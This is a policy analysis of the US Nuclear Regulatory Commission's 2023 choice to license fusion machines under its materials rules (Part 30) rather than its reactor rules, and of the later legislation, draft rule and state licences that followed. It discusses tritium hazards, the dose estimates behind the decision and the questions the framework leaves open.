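# The US decision to regulate fusion lightly, and what it suggests for AI rules

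## How US law licenses fission reactors and radioactive materials

In April 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and radioactive materials, chose to license fusion machines under its rules for radioactive materials rather than its rules for reactors. The memo *Staff Requirements* (Clark, 2023) conveyed the decision to the agency's staff. A fusion machine joins light atomic nuclei and captures the energy they release; nobody has yet run one as a power station. The decision is relevant to people working on rules for artificial intelligence because they must also decide how strictly to treat a technology whose later forms do not exist yet.

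Risk-proportionate regulation means rules whose burden matches the hazard they reduce. US nuclear law works roughly this way. A household smoke detector may contain a little radioactive americium, and its owner needs no licence. A hospital that treats cancer with radioactive sources needs a licence, trained staff and secure storage. A power reactor needs a review that can take years. NRC officials use two narrower terms for parts of this idea. A rule is "risk-informed" if its drafters considered both how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. It is "performance-based" if it sets a required result, such as a maximum radiation dose, and lets the operator choose how to achieve it.

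The agency took decades to apply this thinking to reactors. In their history of NRC reform, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) trace the approach to a 1975 study that estimated the odds and consequences of reactor accidents. Congress's auditors welcomed the method but warned against using it "as the sole or primary basis for regulatory decisions", because data on the risks were limited. The NRC did not begin to grade problems at operating plants by their importance to safety, and scale its response accordingly, until 2000. The auditors' warning applies to any rule meant to match a hazard, since how well the rule fits depends on how well regulators understand the hazard.

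### What can go wrong in a reactor, and in a fusion machine

Fission reactors split heavy atoms. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus breaks apart and releases energy along with two or three neutrons. These can split other nuclei in turn, creating a chain reaction. Operators keep the reaction steady by absorbing the surplus neutrons. If they lose control, power can climb very fast, as it did at Chernobyl in 1986.

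A fission reactor remains dangerous after the chain reaction stops because the fragments of the split atoms, called fission products, are intensely radioactive and keep giving off heat. A reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still makes roughly 200 megawatts in the first moments after shutdown. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for their cooling systems, and three cores melted. Many NRC rules exist to keep the core cool after shutdown, as the Breakthrough Institute notes in *Here Comes Fusion. Will the Regulators be Ready?*. After a serious release, the public would breathe or eat these same fission products, and a large core holds an enormous amount of them.

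Reactors use and produce special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and the forms of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Some of it can be used in bombs, so the rules cover theft and diversion as well as accidents.

Most fusion designs heat deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, to more than 100 million degrees, at which point their nuclei merge into helium and release a fast neutron. The fuel burns only while the machine keeps it hot and confined. If the vessel cracks, air rushes in, the fuel cools and the reaction stops. In *Licensing and Regulating Fusion Energy Systems* (2022), a draft paper that did not bind the agency, NRC staff found that the designs developers were planning contained no special nuclear material and could not sustain a chain reaction. They also cited European studies in which even a total loss of cooling left too little heat to melt the structure.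 In 2023, the NRC said that fusion systems to date pose no "fission product hazard", according to Utility Dive.

Other hazards remain, chiefly tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen with a half-life of about twelve years. Its radiation barely penetrates skin, but tritium forms water that people can drink or inhale, and it seeps through many materials. Neutrons can also injure anyone without shielding while the machine runs, and they make the surrounding metal radioactive. Hot fuel wears away the inner walls, leaving radioactive dust that an accident could stir up. The staff expected most of the waste to be low-level, and none to be the long-lived, highly radioactive kind that must cool before disposal.

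Whether a fusion machine is free of bomb material depends partly on how people use it. An operator could make plutonium by placing uranium in the path of the neutrons. The staff proposed to treat any fusion-fission hybrid as an advanced fission reactor.

The NRC staff judged that mishaps in the designs they examined would add a risk to the public ranging from negligible to that of a fraction of the dose limit for radiation workers, which is 5 rem (50 millisieverts) a year. But they also concluded that every commercial design then known could affect public health to some degree, and that the risk would vary with how much tritium a plant held and whether it made its own. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, was more concerned. It wrote in 2022 that fusion systems at power-plant scale would share features with fission, including heat after shutdown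 and radioactive material that can escape, and that their hazards might resemble those of reactors more than those of accelerators.

Both judgments rest mainly on calculation and on much smaller machines. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, one of the few machines ever to burn tritium, had at most 5 grams of it on site. A plant that released one gigawatt of fusion power from deuterium and tritium would consume about 150 grams of tritium a day, though it could make and recycle tritium as it ran and need not store many days' supply. Some designs use other fuels. The US company Helion plans to run on deuterium and helium-3, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone* (2026). A runaway reaction is physically impossible in any of these designs, but that does not establish how much tritium or dust a full-size plant could release in an accident.

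### How a reactor gets its licence

US law classifies fission reactors as utilization facilities, which must go through the full reactor licensing process. The Atomic Energy Act defines this class broadly enough that it can include any device "peculiarly adapted for making use of atomic energy" in a way that affects public health. The NRC's regulations define it more narrowly, limiting it, with one exception, to machines that sustain a fission chain reaction.

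Under Part 50, the NRC's original rules for licensing reactors, a company needs a construction permit and then an operating licence. It applies for the permit with a preliminary safety analysis and, once the design is complete, for the licence with a final one. In the safety analysis, which is the main part of the application, the company identifies the accidents that the plant must withstand, such as a burst coolant pipe. It then shows by calculation and testing that the fuel would stay cool and the radioactive material would stay inside, even if a piece of safety equipment failed at the same time. NRC engineers check the analysis in detail.

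Under the two-permission system, requirements can change while a plant is being built. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first unit received its construction permit in 1970 and its operating licence in 1976. The second received its permit in 1974 but its operating licence only in 1987, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and the stricter rules that followed. Partly to remove this risk, the NRC later wrote Part 52, which offers a single combined licence before construction starts. But this created a new risk, that small design changes would require licence amendments. Longstreth and colleagues report that builders of the first two reactors under Part 52, at Vogtle in Georgia, needed 180 such changes, and each had to go through the NRC's amendment process.

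A reactor application needs more than approval from the NRC's engineers. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has traditionally reviewed every application, including those for familiar designs. The agency must also study the plant's environmental effects. The law then requires a hearing, even if nobody contests the application. Since 2024 the NRC has held these hearings in writing, which should halve their length. Longstreth and colleagues want Congress to abolish the mandatory hearings, arguing that they add time and cost without helping the public take part.

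The company must also prepare for an accident that its precautions fail to prevent. Emergency plans for a large reactor cover shelter and evacuation within about ten miles and control of food and water within about fifty. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of each large plant must carry private accident insurance and help pay for an accident at any plant in the country if the damage exceeds that plant's insurance. In return, the act caps the industry's liability. Federal law also restricts foreign ownership of utilization facilities.

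The NRC charges applicants for each hour its staff spend on a review. In fiscal 2025 developers of advanced reactors paid $148 an hour, less than half the usual rate. The NRC's recent work has been quick by historical standards. Its staff finished the technical review for the construction permit of TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor in Wyoming, a new design cooled by liquid sodium, in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule and 11 percent under budget. By comparison, the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. TerraPower still needs an operating licence before it can run the plant.

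### How a materials licence works

Part 30 contains the NRC's general rules for licensing byproduct material, which is radioactive material that comes from a reactor or an accelerator. The term excludes special nuclear material and, since 2024, has expressly included radioactive material made by fusion machines. Whoever will possess the material applies for the licence. Hospitals, universities and industrial firms hold most of these licences.

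*Fusion Energy Regulation in the United States* (2026), a guide from the environmental group Clean Air Task Force (CATF), sets out what an applicant for a fusion licence would have to show. The applicant would describe its equipment, buildings, staff training, and programmes for radiation safety and security, and explain how it will prevent contamination and keep doses as low as it reasonably can. It would also report on the environmental effects of building, running and dismantling the machine, and might have to show how it will pay for the dismantling. The regulator would approve the application if the law permits the use, the facilities and staff are adequate to protect health and property, and the applicant meets the other regulations that apply.

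Part 30's emergency planning requirements increase with the hazard. A company that will hold less than 20,000 curies of unsealed tritium, about 2 grams, need not analyse releases beyond its fence or write an emergency plan for them. Above that amount, it must either show that the worst release would give a person offsite no more than 1 rem or submit an emergency plan. A company that cannot meet the 1 rem test may still get a Part 30 licence if it has the plan. One rem is a fifth of a radiation worker's annual limit and ten times the NRC's annual limit for a member of the public from a licensee's normal operations.

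The design review is where a fusion applicant has much less work to do than a reactor developer. A reactor developer must document the whole plant and defend the design before NRC engineers. A fusion applicant has to supply only information relevant to its radioactive material, and reviewers concentrate on its procedures and controls without independently confirming the machine's design. This makes the licence faster to get, but fewer outside experts will have looked for a design flaw. Regulators can attach conditions to a licence, including conditions on design, but they must first recognise that a condition is needed.

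In most of the country, a state agency licenses radioactive materials. A 1959 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act allows the federal regulator, then the Atomic Energy Commission and now the NRC, to transfer its authority over these materials to a state. The governor must request the transfer, and the state's programme must be adequate to protect the public and compatible with the NRC's. Indiana became the 41st of these "Agreement States" in September 2026 and took over about 213 licences, according to Newsroom America's *Indiana Becomes 41st Agreement State, Takes Over Radioactive Materials Oversight* (2026). The NRC reviews each state's work periodically and can take the authority back. It cannot transfer authority over reactors, which Congress kept federal because it doubted that any state would soon have the expertise to judge them.

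So a fusion company may deal with Washington State's health department or, as in World Nuclear News' *Pacific Fusion secures key licence for New Mexico campus* (2026), with a state environment department. By 2022, before the NRC's decision, California, New York, Washington and Wisconsin had already licensed fusion research or technology facilities. Those were small operations, however, and a power station will test state reviewers in ways that a laboratory did not.

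Type One Energy applied to Tennessee in January 2026 for a licence connected with a planned 400-megawatt fusion plant and had it by the start of September, about eight months later, according to World Nuclear News' *Tennessee issues licence for fusion plant* (2026). This is only loosely comparable with TerraPower's 18 months, because TerraPower's reviewers examined the safety of a reactor design and Tennessee's had a much narrower job. The price of such licences is less clear. The NRC has yet to propose its own fees for fusion machines and will do so after it finishes its fusion rule, according to PRIA's *NRC Crafts Regulations for Sci-Fi Fusion Energy Machines*.

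### Fission rules are changing too

Fission companies have gained another way to license reactors since 2023, when the commissioners declined to apply the reactor process to fusion. On March 30, 2026, the NRC issued Part 53, which Congress had ordered in 2019. This optional route sets safety goals for reactors of any type and relies less on requirements written for water-cooled plants. Longstreth and colleagues write that early assessments have found real improvements for some advanced designs, although a 2018 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had predicted that a new route would take years to write and probably would not speed up licensing.

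A larger change began in May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300. In it, he accused the NRC of "trying to insulate Americans from the most remote risks" while ignoring the risks of other energy sources. He told the agency to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to set deadlines for licensing decisions. More than 25 rulemakings followed. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of its reactor rules (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). By early September it had proposed nearly all of the rewrite, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. Part 57, a separate licensing route for very small reactors, was still a proposal in October.

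Some changes are already final. In October the NRC let reactor developers rely on safety evidence from designs that the Department of Energy or the military has already authorized and tested. This was the agency's first completed major change to reactor regulations under the order, as gHale (2026) noted in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*. In November the agency announced a rule that directs the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to focus on new designs and significant safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

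Longstreth and colleagues support several of these steps, including the narrower role for the committee, but fear that making so many changes at once could slow the agency down and reduce public trust in it. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who favours nuclear power, has raised a related worry about the administration's firing of an NRC commissioner. Public support for reactors depends heavily on people believing that the regulator is independent, and faster reviews will do little for the industry if people stop believing this.

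Reactor licensing is therefore moving partway toward the proportionate treatment that fusion received in 2023, though reactors, unlike fusion machines, still need a federal design review. When the NRC published its draft fusion rule, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), it kept the rule separate from the rewrite under the executive order but cautioned that the rewrite would also re-examine Part 30 and could lead to further revisions.

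## How the Commission chose the materials rules for fusion

The NRC is headed by five commissioners, who decide its larger policy questions by written vote. The Commission first took a position on fusion in July 2009, when it asserted authority over any commercial fusion device that was significant to national security or could affect public health and safety. It also told its staff not to spend much effort on rules until commercial fusion became more predictable, according to the NRC's draft fusion rule. The legal basis was the decades-old Atomic Energy Act, which defines atomic energy broadly enough to include energy from "nuclear transformation". Commissioner David Wright writes in *Commissioner Wright’s Comments on SECY-23-0001* that the drafters relied on this broad definition partly so that regulators could regulate fusion.

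Congress ended the wait with the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 (NEIMA), which ordered the NRC to write rules for advanced reactors of every technology by the end of 2027 and defined advanced reactors to include fusion. In 2020 the commissioners asked the staff for a separate set of options on fusion, so that it would not have to fit into Part 53, the rules the staff were then drafting for fission. The staff held six public meetings and brought two state regulators into their working group.

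In November 2022 the commissioners questioned developers, officials and their own staff at a public briefing. A Department of Energy adviser told them that fusion companies had raised more than $5 billion, according to the transcript of the NRC's *Briefing on Regulatory Approaches for Fusion Energy Devices* (2022). They also heard from Edward Lewis-Smith, a British official. His government had faced the same choice and decided that June to leave fusion with its workplace-safety and environmental regulators rather than its nuclear regulator. Some respondents to its consultation had wanted more caution because so much about the machines was uncertain. The government expected the hazard to grow as machines got bigger but not to change in kind, and it promised to reconsider if compelling evidence showed otherwise.

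### The three options

The staff sent their proposals to the commissioners in January 2023 as SECY-23-0001, the NRC's *Options for Licensing and Regulating Fusion Energy Systems* (2023).

Option 1 was to class every fusion machine as a utilization facility. The staff would have written new requirements suited to fusion, probably by adapting Part 53, so a fusion company would not have had to prove that it could cool a uranium core. But the Atomic Energy Act imposes some burdens on all utilization facilities that the NRC cannot remove by rewriting its regulations, including the mandatory hearing, the limits on foreign ownership and the ban on handing licensing to the states. The Price-Anderson insurance scheme would have applied too. Sachin Desai, general counsel of Helion, told the commissioners that his firm did not want to be in it and that ordinary insurers could cover fusion.

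Whether the law required this treatment depended on the meaning of "affect the health and safety of the public". In their September 2022 draft, the NRC staff found that every known commercial fusion design had the potential to do so, which seems to meet the definition. Two months later, they told the commissioners that near-term machines probably did not meet it. This time they set aside routine exposure, which general radiation rules already limit for every licensee, and considered how much the machine itself could add to the harm from an accident. They concluded that it would add little, because the machine would immediately stop producing energy and radioactive material. They also acknowledged that the wording was loose enough for the commissioners to reach the opposite conclusion.

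Option 2 was to use Part 30, with a short rulemaking to add definitions and a list of what applicants must submit. Part 30 covers radioactive material made in accelerators, so the staff had to show that a fusion machine counts as an accelerator, though the definition wasn't written with fusion in mind. They reasoned that it does, because it speeds up charged particles in a vacuum and gives off radiation above the energy given in the definition. But the law then covered accelerator-made material only if it was produced for a commercial, medical or research use. A machine that burns tritium and makes more of it clearly meets that condition. A machine running on other fuels might make radioactive material only unintentionally, and the NRC would then have had no authority over it, leaving any regulation to the states. Congress closed this gap in 2024.

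The staff cited panoramic irradiators, which typically hold 1 to 5 million curies of cobalt-60, as evidence that Part 30 could handle large hazards. Regulators licensed these irradiators case by case from the 1960s and wrote dedicated rules, Part 36, only in 1993, after the technology had stabilized. They are a good precedent for basing rules on experience, but a weaker one for fusion's hazards, because the cobalt in an irradiator is a sealed solid, while tritium is a gas that leaks through hot metal.

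Option 3, the hybrid option, would have regulated machines below some hazard threshold under Part 30 and those above it as utilization facilities. The threshold might have been an amount of tritium, a degree of neutron activation (how radioactive the neutrons make the structure) or an estimated dose beyond the fence. The staff planned to set up Part 30 for the first machines and work out the threshold later. They recommended this option, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *NRC Commissioners vote on regulatory framework for fusion*.

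Options 2 and 3 led to the same licence for the machines that companies were then planning, but they differed over larger machines. Under Option 3, the hybrid, the NRC would commit to a public rulemaking that defines how dangerous a fusion machine must be to need reactor-style rules. Under Option 2, it would make that judgement only if a worrying design appeared.

### The case for the hybrid

The fullest argument for the hybrid came from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in its 2022 letter *Draft SECY White Paper on Licensing and Regulating Fusion Energy Systems*. The committee accepted Part 30 for small machines, which it proposed to limit to less than about 10 grams of tritium in active use and neutron damage that displaces no more than about one in ten atoms in the structure. It wanted the hybrid for larger machines, and work on the criteria to start immediately.

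The committee treated the choice as a decision under uncertainty, because nobody had operated a full-scale fusion plant or produced a detailed design for one. Reactor-style rules for everything would therefore over-regulate many machines, while under Part 30 designers might not do enough for the staff to be confident that a large plant was safe. The committee also doubted that Part 30 would stay simple. If the NRC kept adding requirements as machines grew, it could end up with a patchwork resembling the reactor rules it had tried to avoid.

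In its letter, the committee also accused the staff of making factual errors about the hazard in their draft, including about heat after shutdown. The staff had cited studies in which a fusion machine that lost all cooling would not melt. The committee put the leftover heat in a deuterium-tritium power plant at between 0.01 and 1 megawatt per cubic metre, compared with 0.5 to 1 in today's water-cooled reactors, and concluded that operators would have to manage it. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, since only parts such as the armour facing the hot fuel reach the top of that range, and the structure behind them is much cooler. Still, whether anything melts depends on the plant's design, and the companies had not finished designing their plants.

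In the NRC's *Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2022), the staff agreed with the committee that society's expectations and uncertainty about commercial plants could justify treating some future machines as utilization facilities. They promised more technical detail in the final paper. But they said the committee was picturing older and larger designs. They expected a commercial plant to hold less than 100 grams of tritium, with 0.1 gram or less in the vacuum chamber. They expected an accidental release to expose the public to less than 1 rem.

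### Why the commissioners chose Part 30

All five commissioners voted for Option 2. Annie Caputo voted first, on February 7, 2023, about a month after receiving the paper, and, unusually, published her vote at once. Jeff Baran and Wright voted in early March, and Chair Christopher Hanson and Bradley Crowell on March 31. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2023) shows that everyone except Wright ticked both "approved" and "disapproved", presumably because they accepted one of the staff's options but rejected the one the staff recommended.

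State officials had lobbied for this result. A week before the last votes came in, a committee of the Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors, which represents state radiation regulators, endorsed Caputo's and Baran's positions. It stressed that states were already regulating fusion (CRCPD, 2023). The industry also wanted this result, and critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists later blamed industry pressure for it.

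*Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-23-0001* gives the most direct response to the hybrid approach. Crowell acknowledged the advisory committee's view but thought that setting decision criteria by rule would create uncertainty for near-term designs and could hold back their development. The staff had explained why in their draft and at the November briefing. Criteria would be hard to write for so many kinds of machine, and until they existed, a developer might not know which rules would apply. Even afterwards, a company whose design was close to the threshold could find that a change in its tritium system had turned its machine into a utilization facility.

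Crowell's argument is strongest for the first few years, when companies are raising money for machines that would probably fall well below any sensible threshold. It is weaker for large plants, because Option 2 gives their builders no threshold to design to and the rules could still change. Hanson more modestly said that the NRC should offer "as much regulatory certainty as possible given what we know today", in a statement the NRC (2023) released the day after the decision.

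Wright voted the same way for a different reason. He and Caputo both relied on the Efficiency Principle, one of the NRC's five principles of good regulation, which he quoted: "regulatory activities should be consistent with the degree of risk reduction that they achieve." The principle compares a rule's burden with the danger the rule removes, rather than with how dangerous the machine is. For instance, a fusion plant might pose a real tritium hazard, but a requirement written to stop a uranium core from melting would not reduce it. Wright thought the requirements for utilization facilities would reduce fusion's risks too little to be worth imposing.

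He then set out the kind of machine he had in mind. Paraphrasing traits that he attributed to the staff's paper, he wrote that Part 30 should cover any fusion system with these six characteristics:

1. It contains no fissionable material, so a nuclear chain reaction is impossible.
2. If something goes wrong, it stops producing energy and radioactive material without anyone intervening.
3. After shutdown, the structures that hold radioactive material need no active cooling to keep it confined.
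4. In any credible accident, including sabotage, a person offsite would receive less than 1 rem.
5. The fusion reaction cannot continue without engineered systems, such as those that confine the fuel, maintain the vacuum and inject more fuel.
6. The system neither uses nor makes special nuclear material, and nobody could readily adapt it to do so in a way that created a significant risk of weapons proliferation. Such systems are also absent from the "trigger list" of nuclear exports linked to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

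Wright wanted the staff to come back to the commissioners about any future design that lacked these traits. Some of the traits follow from physics and will hold at any size. For example, a machine without uranium or plutonium cannot have a fission chain reaction. But whether a plant can stay within the dose limit and do without cooling depends on how much tritium it holds, how radioactive its walls become and how well its barriers work. The advisory committee had challenged the staff on these matters.

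### What the order requires

Wright's six characteristics were his own test, and the commissioners did not include them in their order. The order is a memo of less than a page, dated April 13, 2023, which Clark signed as the Commission's secretary. In it, the commissioners approved Option 2 and told the staff to take account of fusion machines that states had already licensed. They also asked for a new volume of licensing guidance so that the NRC and the states would review applications in the same way.

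Under the order, if the staff decide, after consulting the Agreement States, that an expected design "presents hazards sufficiently beyond those of near-term fusion technologies", they must notify the commissioners and recommend what to do. The order contains no threshold or dose figure, and it does not define "sufficiently" or "near-term". A machine with an estimated accident dose of 1.1 rem would go back to the commissioners under Wright's test, but under the order the staff would first have to judge that the extra hazard was large enough. In its 2026 draft rule, the NRC explained that "near-term" refers to a set of characteristics, not a date, and listed five that closely match the first five of Wright's. It gave less than 1 rem only as an example of a low dose.

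The order also tells the staff to examine whether near-term machines need controls against proliferation. These could be export controls or "controls by design", meaning features or conditions of use that make a machine harder to misuse for making bomb material. Much of this came from Crowell. At the November briefing he had asked whether someone could use a fusion machine to make such material. Andrea Veil, who ran the NRC's reactor office, replied that she was not an expert but had not heard of any literature suggesting it. In his vote Crowell cited a 2012 journal article on the subject by Glaser and Goldston. He also noted that the staff had expressly not analysed, in their January paper, whether anyone could adapt the proposed machines to produce special nuclear material. The proliferation condition in Wright's list therefore had less analysis behind it than the others.

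The order did not include two other points Crowell raised. He noted that the NRC's waste categories do not list all the radioactive substances that matter in fusion, and he wanted states to be able to hand fusion licensing back to the NRC if it proved too demanding for them.

The decision also moved responsibility for fusion from the agency's reactor office to the office that handles radioactive materials, according to *Fusion Licensing and Rulemaking Strategy for Fusion Energy Systems* (White, 2023).

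### How tritium becomes a dose

Wright's test and Part 30's emergency planning rules both use the 1 rem figure. This is a small dose for one person: the average American receives about 0.62 rem a year from natural and medical sources, and a lethal dose is around 400 rem, according to slides from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL (2020)).

To estimate whether a plant would stay below 1 rem, an analyst starts with the tritium on site, assumes what share of it escapes, and calculates the resulting dose to a person. The advisory committee offered a shortcut for the last step by calculating that a plant must release less than about 50 grams of tritium, even in the worst case, to stay within federal guidelines for avoiding an evacuation. Those guidelines start at 1 rem, so each gram released corresponds to roughly 0.02 rem.

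The share of tritium that escapes is harder to estimate. The staff's 2022 draft cited a safety analysis for the Joint European Torus, a British fusion experiment, that assumed about 10 percent of the tritium in the vessel could escape. The table applies both that share and a complete release to several inventories. The 10 percent figure is only illustrative for a whole plant, because most of the tritium would be in processing and storage systems that could fail in other ways.

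| Tritium at risk | Share released | Amount released | Approximate dose offsite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 g (vacuum chamber, 2022 staff estimate) | 10% | 0.01 g | 0.0002 rem |
| 0.1 g | 100% | 0.1 g | 0.002 rem |
| 100 g (whole plant, upper end of 2022 staff estimate) | 10% | 10 g | 0.2 rem |
| 100 g | 100% | 100 g | 2 rem |
| 1,000 g (upper end of companies' figures in the 2026 draft rule) | 10% | 100 g | 2 rem |
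| 1,000 g | 100% | 1,000 g | 20 rem |

The answers differ by a factor of 100,000, and they leave out radioactive dust. The dose per gram is also uncertain. Part 30 requires a closer look at any site with more than about 2 grams of unsealed tritium, a threshold based on half of it escaping. That implies about 1 rem for each gram released, fifty times the committee's figure. Screening values like this are based on deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how close people are and how well the wind disperses the release. The chemical form matters even more, because tritium inhaled as water vapour delivers thousands of times the dose of the same amount inhaled as gas.

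Designers can limit how much tritium a single accident could release by dividing it among separate systems, as the committee recommended. But inventory estimates have risen since the vote. In a footnote to the 2026 draft rule, the NRC reports that companies now expect to hold about 5 to 10 million curies, or 500 to 1,000 grams. The committee had predicted near a kilogram, but the staff's 2022 estimate was under 100 grams. Part of the gap between the staff's estimate and the new figure may come from counting, because the staff sometimes used the 100-gram figure only for tritium in active use. If 10 percent of the new inventories were released, a person offsite would receive about 1 to 2 rem. A plant like that could still get a Part 30 licence if it had an emergency plan, but it would fail Wright's test. The NRC's draft rule nonetheless treats these designs as near-term.

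## What Congress, the draft rule and the states have made of the decision

The commissioners' 2023 order was an instruction to the NRC's staff, and later commissioners could have reversed it with another vote. Congress made a reversal harder in July 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, a nuclear energy law whose section 205 deals with fusion. The NRC followed with a draft rule in February 2026. Washington, Tennessee and New Mexico licensed fusion companies in 2026 without waiting for the final rule.

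### What section 205 changed

The act added the term "fusion machine" to the Atomic Energy Act. The term covers any machine that can transform atomic nuclei through fusion and directly capture and use the products, such as particles or heat. Tennessee uses the same two-part definition (State of Tennessee, *Tennessee Powers Up With First-In-The-Nation Fusion Regulations Starting June 9*). The definition sets no limit on size or tritium, so it covers both a small prototype and a power station holding a kilogram of tritium.

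Section 205 also closed the gap in the definition of byproduct material. Material from an ordinary accelerator still counts only if someone made it for commercial, medical or research use, but the act drops that condition for fusion machines, which it treats as a kind of accelerator. The steel wall of a fusion vessel, for example, becomes radioactive over years of exposure to neutrons. A lawyer could have argued that the wall lay outside the NRC's authority because nobody made it radioactive for one of those uses, but it now counts as byproduct material regardless of the owner's intent.

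In May 2026 the industry's trade group, the Fusion Industry Association, wrote to the NRC that the draft rule leaves fusion "permanently and completely separated" from fission regulation, according to Axios' *Fusion energy poised for simpler U.S. review*. The statute does not go that far. Section 205 classifies the radioactive material that a fusion machine makes but does not mention utilization facilities, and a machine can be a utilization facility and also make byproduct material, as every fission reactor does.

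The Atomic Energy Act's broad definition of a utilization facility still stands, so the commissioners could probably move a hazardous fusion design into that class. But they would have to write a new regulation and perhaps defend it in court. A company could argue that Congress knew of the 2023 decision and endorsed it, and since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. State regulators would also lose authority over the design.

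If a large plant worried regulators, they could use a licence condition to require its owner to keep less tritium on site. That would be easier than changing the plant's legal class.

### What an applicant would submit

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Fusion Machine Rulemaking Status* (2026), the staff sent their draft rule to the commissioners in December 2024, and the NRC published it 14 months later. The 2023 vote had already given companies most of the relief. The NRC expects the rule itself to save about $1.38 million net, mainly by making applications clearer.

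Under the draft rule, a fusion company would add to the usual materials application a general description of the machine, its plans for inspection and maintenance, and its method for tracking radioactive material. It would also summarize its operating and emergency procedures. The summary must cover shielding, radiation monitors, entry controls, and interlocks, which are devices that stop a machine from running in unsafe conditions. A company whose design does not fit this list could instead explain how it differs and why it is still safe, and supply any other information the NRC requested in talks before the application. The draft does not cover approval of a standard design for mass production, on which Congress asked for a separate report.

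Two NRC staff members objected to this approach in an "alternative view" included with the 2024 draft. They wrote that fusion power plants "can have hazards and waste streams significantly beyond those of particle accelerators", because the plants would generate far more power and run much hotter. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New NRC Draft Rule for Licensing Fusion Reactors* (2024) supported their objection. In it, Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, called for thorough evaluation of fusion plants from design through operation and warned of "catastrophic accidents". The group also complained that the NRC would regulate the plants' radioactive materials but not their operational safety.

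That complaint is too broad, since applicants must describe their operating procedures and safety systems. The NRC adds that it can demand more information before it grants a licence and can impose any condition that safety requires. This reply addresses the agency's powers, but the dissenters also worry about what its reviewers will examine. A reviewer with only a general description of a machine may not notice that a failing magnet could break a tritium pipe, and so may not impose a condition to address that risk.

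Lyman's warning of catastrophe is harder to assess. By the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' figure, releasing a full kilogram of tritium would produce an offsite dose of about 20 rem, which would justify an evacuation but is far below a lethal dose. Under the more pessimistic assumptions behind Part 30's screening threshold, the same release would be lethal. Neither estimate is for a real plant. An independent safety analysis of a finished design could narrow the range, but a Part 30 review does not include such an analysis.

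### Emergency plans

The draft keeps Part 30's 1 rem test for offsite emergency plans. Companies now expect to hold 250 to 500 times the amount of tritium that triggers the test, so their plants would have to pass it or have an offsite plan. An owner whose plant passes would need only onsite procedures, such as those for cleaning up a spill or calling in the fire service.

The Breakthrough Institute's *The Fusion Framework* supports licensing fusion under Part 30 but objects to making these plans optional. It notes that Part 57, the NRC's proposed rule for very small fission reactors, takes a different approach, and suggests that requiring even a simple plan would be more consistent. CATF is more comfortable with the choice, because a company can either design its plant to keep the offsite dose low or plan for a larger one.

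For the first plants, the Breakthrough Institute has the better argument. The owner's estimate depends on how much tritium would escape in an accident, which nobody has measured at full scale. People near the plant would most need an emergency plan if the estimate were wrong, and a simple one should cost little compared with the plant.

### Keeping track of tritium

Tritium is a security concern as well as a health hazard. Nuclear weapons use it to increase their explosive power, and a warhead probably needs only a few grams. Under rules from the early 1970s, a company must report any attempt to steal more than 10 curies, about a milligram. If 1 curie or more goes missing and could expose the public, the company must report the loss immediately. It must also report smaller losses, down to about a microgram, if the tritium is still missing after 30 days.

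Fusion plant owners will struggle to meet these standards because tritium soaks into a plant's walls, burns as fuel and forms in the "blanket", a layer around the hot fuel where neutrons turn lithium into tritium. Even if an owner with 1,000 grams of tritium could measure the inventory to within 0.1 percent, the uncertainty would be 1 gram, or about 10,000 curies, a thousand times the amount that triggers a theft report. The NRC concedes that companies may not be able to detect every loss from their inventory records. One state has already raised the reporting threshold for a licensee that could not account for small amounts.

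The Breakthrough Institute considers fixed reporting thresholds a poor fit for tritium, a fuel that fusion plants constantly make and consume. The NRC has not settled the matter. Its draft guidance lets companies calculate part of their inventory by computer, and the agency asked the public whether to raise the thresholds. Higher thresholds would spare regulators many meaningless reports, but they would not help anyone notice the theft of a few grams. Locks, seals and monitors on storage and fuel-processing systems, which hold most of the tritium that a thief could remove, would probably do more against theft.

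However, the NRC's extra physical security rules may not apply. They cover large quantities of listed radioactive substances, and tritium is not listed because the agency does not consider it dangerous enough. Neutrons may create other unlisted substances in a machine's walls that do need guarding. The NRC says it will deal with these case by case because it does not yet know what they will be.

### Waste and environmental review

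The same uncertainty affects waste. The NRC's waste categories have the gaps Crowell noted because the agency based its classification tables on the waste it expected in the early 1980s. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked the agency in 2022 to consider revising the tables, but the NRC declined to revise them in this rule because companies have not yet chosen, or even developed, many of their materials.

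For now, the company could either show that its waste matches the description of an existing class or send it to a disposal site that has studied what would happen if someone later dug into it by accident, and that person's dose must not exceed 0.5 rem a year. This lets the first plants dispose of unfamiliar waste before the tables change, but it leaves much of the work to the disposal sites. The Breakthrough Institute worries that the NRC is creating this route before finishing a broader revision of its waste rules, which could affect both fusion and fission.

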